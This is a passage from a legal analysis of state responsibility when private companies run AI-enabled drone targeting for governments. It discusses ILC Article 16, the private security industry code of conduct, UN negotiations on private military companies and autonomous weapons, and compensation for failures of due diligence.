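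The International Law Commission's commentary adds that the assisting state must have meant to facilitate the wrongful conduct. Many lawyers think this goes beyond the text, which mentions only knowledge. State C would say that it wanted State A to win the war and regretted the civilian deaths, which is probably true of most governments that share intelligence. That could be enough to defeat the claim if intent is required. If knowledge is sufficient, the families would need to show that reports of the earlier strikes had reached State C before it sent more images.

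Article 16 also depends on attribution. It covers only help to a state, so if Company B's strike is not State A's act, State C has not assisted a wrongful strike by State A. Help given directly to the company falls outside the article. The families could reply that State A committed a different wrong, such as flying the drones without reasonable precautions, and that the images helped it do so. They would be better off relying on State C's own duties, which do not depend on how a court classifies the strike.

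### The companies' code of conduct

In November 2010 the security industry adopted its own rules, the International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers. The code's 70 provisions cover matters such as the use of force, detention and incident reporting. An association called ICoCA certifies companies, monitors them and hears complaints, but it cannot compel a company to produce evidence or impose a binding settlement. Asaf Lubin writes in *AI Broke the Code* that the number of participating states and companies has fallen significantly.

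Governments can give the code more force. Swiss law, for example, requires companies that provide security services abroad from Switzerland to sign up to it, and forbids them to take a direct part in hostilities. A home state with a similar law could cite it as evidence of its diligence.

Lubin argues that the code does not fit companies whose product is AI. Its definition of security services includes intelligence and surveillance for armed forces, but he thinks it still assumes that the danger comes from armed people on the ground. A cloud provider or satellite operator can be essential to a targeting system and still fall outside the definition. He gives Anduril, an American company whose Lattice software combines data from many sensors to detect threats, as a borderline case. Some of its work would count as support for armed forces, but products that move between civilian and military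 customers are harder to classify. Lubin would define security services by their effects.

Lubin's other main criticism is of Article 25, which requires companies to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that nobody uses their goods and services to violate human rights or humanitarian law. He objects that this focuses on use, whereas designers make many of the important choices in software before anyone uses it. But he thinks the article's bar on goods and services derived from violations might justify making a company delete a model that it trained on unlawfully gathered data.

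Lubin is right that the code says too little about design, but Article 25 may be more useful than he suggests. A company that sells targeting software without testing it on buses has hardly taken reasonable steps to prevent unlawful attacks, even though the failure came before the sale. A more serious weakness is that the code binds only companies that join it. An effects-based definition would cover many software companies that don't see themselves as part of the security industry and have little reason to sign. They would need pressure from their customers, the most important of which are governments.

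### The UN talks on private military companies

The Working Group on the use of mercenaries, one of two UN bodies with similar names that deal with these companies, consists of independent experts. Its technology report, A/HRC/63/31, went to the Human Rights Council in September 2026. *Submission to the UN Working Group on the Use of Mercenaries* (2026), which the Canadian research group Citizen Lab sent while the experts were preparing that report, argues that weak accountability has allowed mercenary spyware to spread and urges governments to stop relying on the private sector for digital operations.

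That advice is much stricter than a duty of care, but long supply chains make it understandable. Company B might license its recognition software from a firm in State D, which bought its training pictures from a firm in State E. Each government could say it had checked its own company and had no reason to check the others. The families might then have five states to pursue and no clear evidence against any of them. State A is still the best target, because it alone could have insisted on records from the whole chain before anyone flew.

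The other body, made up of governments, is drafting an international instrument on private military and security companies. The Human Rights Council set up the body in 2017 and renewed its mandate in 2020 and 2023, according to ICoCA (2025). The mandate is to develop a regulatory framework "without prejudging the nature thereof" (United Nations, 2022), so governments have not had to decide whether the result will be a treaty.

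According to Lubin, the revised fourth draft, which governments discussed in April 2025, listed "prohibited activities" that states may not contract out, including combat operations, detention and interrogation. Under such a rule, State A would break the law by hiring Company B to carry out strikes, regardless of who controlled the drones. Earlier versions used the term "inherently state functions" and also covered intelligence collection, police powers and the transfer of military knowledge.

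Dropping intelligence collection from the list of prohibited work makes a large difference for AI. The ban would still cover a company that flies armed drones, but one that watches the video or supplies a list of targets could say that it only provides information to soldiers. Contractors and software already do both of these jobs for the American military. A government could therefore comply with the ban and still rely on a company to find nearly all its targets.

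Governments have since moved on to a revised fifth draft. In *PI's recommendations to amend draft instrument on private military and security companies*, Privacy International proposes adding the right to privacy throughout that text because the companies use surveillance technology. Governments discussed the draft at the group's seventh session, apparently in the last week of April 2026. As far as is publicly known, they have not adopted it or decided whether it will be binding. If the 2023 mandate ran for three years, as the 2020 one did, the Human Rights Council had to decide in the autumn of 2026 whether the talks would continue.

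### What the talks on autonomous weapons left out

The expert group's December 2025 draft did not mention contractors or attribution. Its most relevant sentence obliged states to prevent and suppress violations "by persons or on territory under their jurisdiction". A court could treat a company as a person for this purpose, so the sentence might have applied to both State A and State C. Its apparent model, a 1996 protocol on landmines, is slightly broader because it covers persons and territory under a state's "jurisdiction or control". The omission of "or control" could matter for a government that hires a foreign company to fly drones in a third country.

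Another paragraph would have been more useful against home states. Under it, states "shall refrain from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully. The group's chair removed it on 3 September 2026, the day before the final report, according to the United Nations transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Armenia wanted the text to deal with transfers. Without the paragraph, the report is mainly about states that use these weapons and adds little to the duties of a state whose companies sell them.

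The remaining wording can also be read in different ways. Türkiye understood the report to create no new obligations, including in the provision on legal reviews. It also told the group that nothing in the report should require anyone to share source code or training data, according to a UN transcript. If other governments take that view, a reviewer who needs a company's data will have to get it through the contract. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch complained that the report did not fully reflect the progress of the talks, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

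The review conference in November did not open those negotiations. According to Løvold, at about two in the morning on the last night, the proposed mandate was still to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. The Swiss president of the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward", according to JURIST, while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Governments could use the next two years of drafting to add a sentence on companies that operate the weapons for them, but for now victims of such companies have to rely on the older duties.

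### Whether a finding of poor diligence is worth less

The main objection to these claims is that they misdescribe what the state did, and for many victims the description matters as much as compensation. If State A hired Company B to fight its air war, a judgment that A supervised B badly makes A sound like a careless regulator. Bosnia had a similar complaint in 2007, when the International Court of Justice held that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide but had not committed it.

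Victims may also receive less money. In 1918 a dismissed employee of a mine in Mexico shot and killed its American superintendent, Byron Janes, in front of witnesses, and the authorities made little effort to catch him. A claims commission held in 1925 that Mexico was responsible only for its own failure. It awarded Janes's family $12,000 for the resulting distress and insecurity, and treated his death as a separate loss. Serbia paid Bosnia nothing for failing to prevent the genocide.

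Other cases had better results for the claimants. In the Corfu Channel case, Albania's fault was failing to warn British ships about the mines, but in 1949 the International Court awarded Britain £843,947 for the loss of one destroyer, the damage to another and the deaths and injuries of sailors. Colombia had to compensate the families of Pueblo Bello for the deaths and disappearances themselves. In 2022 the International Court ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of Congo $325 million for its conduct in the war there, including its failure to restrain armed groups in Ituri, a province it had occupied. For harm in Ituri, Uganda had to prove that its failure was not the cause. Congo had claimed more than $11 billion, and the court did not say how much of its award was for the failure to restrain armed groups.

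These awards suggest that compensation for poor diligence is not always low. It depends largely on whether proper care would have prevented the harm. If State A knew that a drone had hit a civilian van on Monday and did not ground the fleet before the bus strike on Thursday, the causal link is clear and the families have a good claim for the whole loss. If it merely failed to order one more laboratory test, they would have to prove what the test would have shown and what officials would have done about it. The UN's International Law Commission is now studying both issues, and the UN lists first reports by Penelope Ridings on due diligence and by Mārtiņš Paparinskis on compensation for wrongful acts.

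The usual reply to the objection is that a weaker finding is better than none. This is persuasive as far as proof is concerned, because a failure of diligence is easier to prove than effective control, which requires messages between the ministry and the company about a particular operation. A claimant who relies on diligence can ask State A for its weapons review, its inspection reports and its inquiry into the strike. If State A has none of these, their absence is strong evidence of a breach.

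But a diligence claim can fail where attribution would succeed. Suppose State A tested the drones, inspected Company B weekly and investigated the strike promptly, but the technician had secretly lowered the threshold the night before the strike. State A's officials took reasonable care, so the diligence claim fails. If State A's law had empowered the company to use force, Articles 5 and 7 would still attribute the technician's conduct, including his carelessness, to State A. The families should therefore plead both claims, although judges who find the diligence claim easy may decide it without ruling on attribution.
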